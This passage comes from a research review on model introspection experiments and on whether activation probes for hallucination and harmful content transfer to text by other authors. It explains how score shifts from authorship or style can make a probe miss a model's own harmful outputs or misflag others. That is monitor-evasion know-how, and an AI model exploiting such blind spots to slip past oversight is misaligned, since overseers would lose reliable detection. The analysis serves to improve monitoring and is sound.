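The tests covered nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, along with variants trained to refuse less. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many others showed smaller ones. Lindsey gives the apology rates only in charts and reports the largest drop for each model over all layers and strengths. Picking the largest drop can make noise look like a small effect. If a model's true apology rate were always 90%, the largest drop among 50 settings with 50 trials each would still be roughly 10 points. Lindsey partly offsets this by comparing with the lower of two baselines.

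Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier intention when it decides whether it meant to say the word. But adding "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence also changes everything it computes afterwards, which could explain the result in two ways without the model looking up a stored intention. The word becomes a more likely reply, so it is less surprising when it appears. The model could also judge afresh whether "bread" is a sensible association with the sentence, which its activations now partly connect with bread.

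One way to test for a stored intention would be to attribute the same word to another speaker. If adding "bread" made Claude equally willing to believe that this speaker had meant to say it, the effect would come from how well the word fits the sentence. If the change appeared only for Claude's own replies, the case for a stored intention would be much stronger.

The experiment also doesn't show when the model checks whether its answer was prefilled. Llama's verdict changed after its answer was complete, whereas Lindsey's intervention came before the inserted word and so altered the activations at that word. A probe at the inserted word might find the difference.

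### What injection results show

Researchers disagree about whether such experiments show that models can observe their own internal states. Most of the debate is about another test by Lindsey, who told models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection when there was none.

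*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. The models detected an injection far more often than they correctly identified the injected concept.

| Model | Noticed an injection, best layer | Named the right concept, best layer | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
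| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

The researchers argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then mostly guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it noticed about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. Qwen apparently named the concept mainly because continued steering pushed it to talk about it.

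A general sense that something is unusual can't explain the prefill result. It would have the same effect whichever concept was injected, and it would more likely lead Claude to disown the word than to accept it. The prefill test doesn't require Claude to identify the concept, only to detect that a word already in the conversation fits its altered state. But if steering makes a model more likely to say a concept, as Lederman and Mahowald argue, it also makes an inserted word for that concept look more like something the model would have said. Their account of correct guesses therefore supports the simpler explanation of the prefill result, that the injection changes the word's probability.

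In another of their experiments, they replaced the model's reply to the instructions, "Ok.", with the concept word itself, such as "Bread." Neither model then reported an injected thought unless there was an injection, so an odd word in the assistant's turn was evidently not enough to prompt a report. They did not ask whether the model had meant to say the word, but the result suggests that models detect injections and prefills from different evidence. Results from Opus 4.1 also suggest this, since the prefill effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer, while injection detection worked best about two thirds of the way up.

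A bias towards answering "yes" may explain part of the apparent detection. At many layers, injection made the models just as likely to say that another model had received a thought. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that such a bias could fully explain Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no answers. However, that model could often tell which of ten sentences contained an early-layer injection. For the prefill test, Lindsey's random concepts rule out a bias that any injection would cause.

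Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from unusual text. They instructed the model in the prompt to be obsessed with a concept and left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B often classified this as an injected thought, and it performed near chance when choosing between an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention. The false alarms after the cache exchange fit this finding. In that experiment, the model reported a prefill when the researchers had instead changed its stored question, so its verdict indicates a mismatch but not its cause.

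*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces injection detection to features that respond shortly after the injection and suppress later features that favor the answer "No". This makes it more plausible that models have a real anomaly detector, but the paper leaves open whether the same mechanism is used in other kinds of introspection, so it can't be assumed to explain prefill detection.

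Detection also varies between studies of the same model. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result for one of the two models in which Lederman and Mahowald found detection. Its criterion was apparently stricter, and its author suspects that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. Since Lindsey tested only Claude models, the prefill result could also be specific to them.

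### Evidence from a 32-billion-parameter model

An experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct more closely resembles the cache exchange. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked about the injection in a new message, so any trace of it had to come from the cache.

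With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. After the model read a text explaining how introspection might work, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The answers depended heavily on the prompt, in ways that are hard to explain. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when meaningless filler text came before a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient. In Llama-3.3-70B, the text about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

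The model could also pick the injected concept from a list of nine better than chance. At best, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, roughly as much as narrowing nine candidates down to three. It never identified "bread" or "cats". Its above-chance accuracy counts against a purely content-agnostic account, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognizing them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out.

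Information about a concept can persist in the cached entries of earlier text and influence a later answer, as Lindsey's explanation of the prefill result requires. This doesn't imply that the model treats the information as an intention.

The signal was also stronger inside the network than in the answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated each layer's activations into word probabilities, "yes" became most likely around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then dropped sharply. A model may therefore represent evidence of an intervention even when it denies one. This is another reason not to infer activations from the varying detection rates that Wang and colleagues found in frontier models. The layer measurements come from the position where the answer forms, after the question about injection, so they don't show that a probe would find the same signal on the earlier text.

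Neither Lederman and Mahowald nor Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the prefill test. With an open-weight model, researchers could insert an unrelated word, let the model process it normally, and only then add the matching concept to the cached entries of the preceding sentence. If the model then accepted the word as its own, it would be checking the stored sentence when asked, as Llama appears to check the stored question. If it accepted the word only when the concept was added before the word was processed, its answer would depend on something computed at the word itself, which researchers could look for with a probe.

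## Hallucination probes tested on text by other authors

If another author's version of a text shifts the average activation by $\delta$, the score of a linear probe with direction $w$ changes by $w^{\top}\delta$. For example, if $w$ is $(1, 0)$, a shift of $(0, 10)$ doesn't change the score, but a shift of $(1, 0)$ raises it by 1. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so an unrelated shift of length 10 would change the score of a probe of length 1 by only about 0.16.

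However, a shift due to style, context or self-recognition may well be related to what a probe detects. For example, Llama-3-8B's self-recognition vector responds to friendly prose, and a probe for hostile intent might also respond to friendliness, but with the opposite sign.

### What a shift does to the verdicts

In an invented example, a probe's scores on the model's own text average 0 for harmless texts and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. With a threshold of 1, the probe catches 84% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results on external text under different shifts.

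| Text | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 16% | 84% | 92% |
| External, all scores 1 higher | 50% | 98% | 92% |
| External, all scores 1 lower | 2% | 50% | 92% |
| External, only harmless scores 1 higher | 50% | 84% | 76% |
| Half self-generated, half external with all scores 1 higher | 33% | 91% | 90% |

When every score rises by 1, half of the harmless texts cross the threshold. The AUROC stays at 92% because it depends only on the order of the scores. Raising the threshold to 2 would restore the original error rates, but an evaluation that reports only AUROC will not reveal that the threshold needs to change.

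A new threshold can't completely fix the other two cases. If authorship raises only the scores of harmless examples, the two classes move closer together and the probe ranks them less accurately. If the probe monitors both self-generated and external text, any single threshold is wrong for at least one kind of text, although the AUROC for the mixture falls by only about 2 points.

### When authorship predicts the label

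The damage can be greater if authorship matches the label in the training data. This could easily happen when a model refuses to write harmful text, so researchers sample the harmless examples from the model and take the harmful ones from elsewhere.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful content adds 2 to the first coordinate, and external authorship adds 3 to the second. If all harmless training texts are self-generated and all harmful ones are external, the class averages are $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 3)$. Because the two coordinates have equal and independent spread, the best linear probe points from one average to the other, so $w = (2, 3)$, and the threshold halfway between them is 6.5.

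| Text | Average score | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, self-generated (as in training) | 0 | 4% |
| Harmful, external (as in training) | 13 | 96% |
| Harmful, self-generated | 4 | 24% |
| Harmless, external | 9 | 76% |

On held-out texts from the same dataset, this probe has an AUROC of 99.5%. On self-generated text alone, its AUROC is 78%, below the 92% that the first coordinate would give by itself. It misses three quarters of the model's own harmful texts and flags three quarters of the harmless texts by others. The remedy is to include text by every author in both classes, or at least to test the probe separately on each author's text.

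Hallucination research has run into this problem with task type instead of authorship. A hallucination is a statement that sounds plausible but is false, or that the source material given to the model doesn't support. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined results on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied material, with the unsupported parts marked by human annotators. For Llama-2-7B, hallucinations appeared in 86% of the responses that turned structured data into prose, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

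A rule that labels every data-to-text response as hallucinated and every other response as sound has an AUROC of 71%. ReDeEP, the leading detector based on a model's internals, reached 73% to 75% depending on the version, and two probe-based detectors reached 70% and 71%. A linear probe also identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly from activations. Dubanowska and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect hallucinations, which had an AUROC of 80% over all tasks but only 64% to 69% within each task, and 51% on another dataset, SQuAD.

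A probe could use authorship as the same sort of shortcut, because a classifier can separate a model's own summaries from human ones almost perfectly by reading the model's activations. When the two classes in a dataset have different authors, a high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects the labeled property.

### Five models' probes on each other's answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of probes on text by different authors in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes to find made-up or incorrect entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers by chat models. The prompts asked for as many specifics as possible on subjects such as medicine, law and the lives of well-known people.

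Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labeled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 entities. The researchers also inserted 904 known errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. The labeling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities, so the labels are quite noisy.

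The linear probe gives each token $i$ a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

$$p_i = \sigma\left(w^{\top} h_i^{(l)} + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $l$ is a layer about 95% of the way up the network. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. If another author's text raised $w^{\top}h_i$ by the same amount at every token, the entities would stay in the same order by score, but more of them would score above a fixed threshold, as in the invented example.

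A second type, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the weights in all the layers below the one it reads. It is more accurate, but it changes the activations it reads. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 87% and the LoRA probe 90%, compared with 71% for a detector that flags improbable tokens. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones and the LoRA probe 72%. These probes had been trained on labeled text written by all five models in the study.

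For the cross-author test, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each model only on that model's own answers. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each probe then scored all five models' answers to the same 2,000 prompts. In five of the 25 combinations, the model reading the text had also written it. The AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 2 to 4 points of the same-model result. Training a probe on Mistral with answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own changed its performance by at most 2 points.

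Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture "model-agnostic features of factuality" rather than signals specific to the model that wrote the text. The result makes it unlikely that these probes depend heavily on reading their own model's text, but how much they depend on it is harder to determine. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, and every probe did better on answers by smaller models, so comparing same-model results with the rest mixes the effect of authorship with these two influences. Averaging the gaps in both directions for each pair of models, as with entropy in the cross-reading experiment, would remove both influences and show whether probes still do better on their own model's text.

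Obeso and colleagues plausibly explain why larger models' answers are harder for a small model's probe to judge. A large model may state correct but obscure facts that the small model doesn't know, and the probe can't easily tell these from inventions. If so, the probe's accuracy depends more on what the reading model knows than on who wrote the text.

The test reports only AUROC, which would not change if every score on another model's text were higher or lower by the same amount. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a threshold set on the probed model's own text would work on other text. The LoRA additions could also have learned to ignore differences in style that would affect a plain linear probe. All five writers are chat models, and human text may differ from a model's own text much more than another chat model's text does.

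### Probes on models that wrote none of the text

Later work also found that the model used to detect hallucinations need not be the one that wrote the text. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), researchers trained each detector on its own model's answers to trivia questions and tested it on other models' answers. The paper reports that patterns specific to the writing model help, but the best detector for a given model's answers was usually the one on the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

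*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests the harder task of locating where a hallucination begins. It compares Mistral-7B's own activations with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reading Mistral's text. Qwen's activations scored higher with two elaborate classifiers that label all tokens jointly (0.242 against at most 0.221, and 0.227 against 0.172, where 1 is perfect), but Mistral's own scored slightly higher with two simpler classifiers. A linear probe is closer to the simpler classifiers, so the result doesn't show that a separate model's activations are generally better.

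In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used plain linear probes, which makes their results more relevant to ordinary monitoring. They gave RAGTruth responses to three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B as ordinary text, after the source material and the question. They averaged the middle-layer activations over each response and trained one probe for each of the four models, using responses by six generators. AUROC was 88% to 89% on test responses by the same six generators. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 2 points.

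But authorship partly predicts the label in this dataset. Two of the six generators hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. The overall rate was 35% and each generator wrote the same number of test responses, so the other four must have averaged about 47%. A rule that flagged every response by those four, and none by the other two, would have an AUROC of 68% without checking whether any statement was supported. The probes did far better than that. Their performance also fell only slightly when a generator was left out, which suggests that they don't mainly recognize individual writers. Related generators, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in RAGTruth, could still share a style that helps the probe with the one left out.

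The fixed threshold was a bigger problem than the ranking. Rathmayr and colleagues evaluated it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated responses that the probe flags). For the largest reading model, F1 was 0.76 across all responses but only about 0.40 on responses from the two generators that rarely hallucinate.

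Most of this drop probably comes from the rarity of hallucinations, as the researchers also suggest. A probe that catches 84% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 16% of the others has an F1 of 0.79 when 35% of the responses are hallucinated, but 0.51 when 10% are, even if its scores haven't shifted. The measured F1 is lower still, so a shift may have contributed, or these two generators' errors may be harder to detect. Reporting the share of non-hallucinated responses flagged for each generator would help distinguish these explanations, because that share doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are.

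The reading models wrote none of the text used to train or test the probes. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can transfer from some outside authors to others, which is useful for monitoring closed models. It does not test how a probe trained on a model's own text performs on external text.

### Sampled errors and edited ones

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), an older study, found much worse transfer in some conditions. It used Llama-2-13B, a base model, on three tasks where the response should follow from supplied material: summarizing news, answering in a conversation, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. The sampled data were Llama's own responses, in which annotators marked unsupported passages. The edited data used responses written by people. For the news task, annotators had altered human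 summaries to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, the researchers kept the human response and changed the source material so that the two no longer agreed.

The probes combined activations from many tokens and layers. The table gives their F1 for detecting responses with a hallucination:

| Training data → test data | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled → sampled | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
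| Edited → sampled | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Sampled → edited | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Edited → edited | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

F1 depends on the threshold, so a score of 0.17 may not mean that the probe failed completely. Half of the edited summaries contained an error, and the probe must have caught only about 10% of those, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. It may have been unable to tell summaries with errors from sound ones, or it may have given all human summaries low scores. In the invented example, lowering every score by 2.3 reduces F1 from 0.84 to 0.18 while AUROC stays at 92%. So this result doesn't have to conflict with the good transfer found by Obeso and colleagues, who measured ranking rather than verdicts at a threshold.

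Human authorship alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since the probes trained on Llama's text worked well on human text in the other two tasks. They had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94 there, while a probe that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that the news result arose because their definition of a hallucination differs from the one used for the edited summaries.

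Transfer in the other direction suggests that the kind of error matters. On Llama's own restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edited data had an F1 of 0.71, no better than random guessing at the most favorable rate. The edits had removed or replaced restaurant attributes at random, and a probe can learn to spot the resulting mismatches without learning to recognize the mistakes a model makes on its own. In the cross-author test by Obeso and colleagues, by contrast, a chat model made every error while trying to answer a question.

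The three tasks thus change both the author and the origin of the errors. Another result bears on authorship alone. CH-Wang and colleagues trained new probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B while these models were given responses written by the 13B model, and detection did not differ significantly. However, the models are closely related, and whether a model wrote the text itself matters less for a base model than for a chat model.

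### Data that match what a model knows

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports in a footnote that a probe trained on data not specific to a model was worse at detecting that model's hallucinations than one trained on data built for it. This seems to contradict the idea that hallucination probes are independent of the model. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), also argues for training data specific to each model.

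Their data are specific to what the model knows. For each trivia question, the researchers collected six short answers from the model. They treated the answer as known if all six were correct and as unknown if none were. They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful. Such errors occurred on 4% to 14% of the known questions.

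Different models made these errors on different questions. Even among questions that two models both had the knowledge to answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. If researchers use Mistral's errors to label the training data for a probe on Llama, many of the labels will be wrong, because Llama may have answered those questions correctly or lacked the knowledge to answer them.

The author's style can hardly matter here, because answers were at most five tokens long. If Llama and Mistral both answer "Arctic fox" to the same prompt, Llama's activations are the same whether it sampled the answer itself or was given Mistral's. Any advantage of model-specific data must therefore come from which answers and labels the data contain.

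This makes the finding compatible with the cross-author test. A probe for whether a citation exists can transfer between authors because the label is the same whichever model reads the text. Whether a model gave a wrong answer despite knowing the right one depends on the model, so a probe for that needs new labels for each model.

### A test that changes only the author

None of these studies keeps the claims in a text fixed while changing who wrote it, and a limited literature search found no other study that does. In the cross-author test, the five models answered the same prompts, but their answers contained different facts and different mistakes.

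A suitable experiment could start from annotated answers by two chat models, A and B. Each model would rewrite all the answers, including its own, with instructions to keep every claim and copy all names, dates and citations exactly. Every claim would then exist in A's wording and in B's, with the same label. The experimenters would need to check that the rewrites had neither corrected errors nor added new ones. Because both models would rewrite every answer, the two authors' texts would not differ in whether they had been rewritten.

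Model A would then read both versions in the assistant's turn after the original question. It should process both as prompts and at the same numerical precision. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precisions for training and testing, AUROC fell by 2 to 16 points, which is as large as many of the effects this kind of experiment would be designed to detect.

Let $a(x_i^A)$ and $a(x_i^B)$ be the scores that A's probe gives to entity $i$ in the two versions. For the $n_y$ entities with label $y$ (0 for supported, 1 for hallucinated), the average shift is

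$$\Delta_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\left[a(x_i^B) - a(x_i^A)\right]$$

If $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ were equal, B's wording would shift the scores of both classes by the same amount, so adjusting the threshold might be enough. If $\Delta_0$ were larger than $\Delta_1$, the scores of supported entities would move closer to those of hallucinated ones, and the probe would probably rank them less accurately. With 400 independent pairs per class and a standard deviation of 1 in the score differences, the experiment could measure each shift to within about 0.1.

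A shift measured only with model A's probe could arise because model B writes in a way that raises every model's score, for instance by sounding less certain. To isolate the effect of a model reading its own wording, one could repeat the measurement with a probe on B, express both results in units of each probe's spread, and average the two gaps. Versions written by people would cost more, but they are necessary if the probe's training data or intended use includes human text.

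A's rewrites are self-generated but not fully on-policy, because A wrote them when instructed to rewrite and then reads them as an answer to the question. Scoring A's original answers as well would show how much this matters. If the originals and A's rewrites got the same scores while B's rewrites got different ones, the probe would be responding to wording. If both sets of rewrites got similar scores that differed from the originals' scores, the probe would be responding to a change that rewriting causes regardless of author, such as the loss of the context in which A first wrote the answer.
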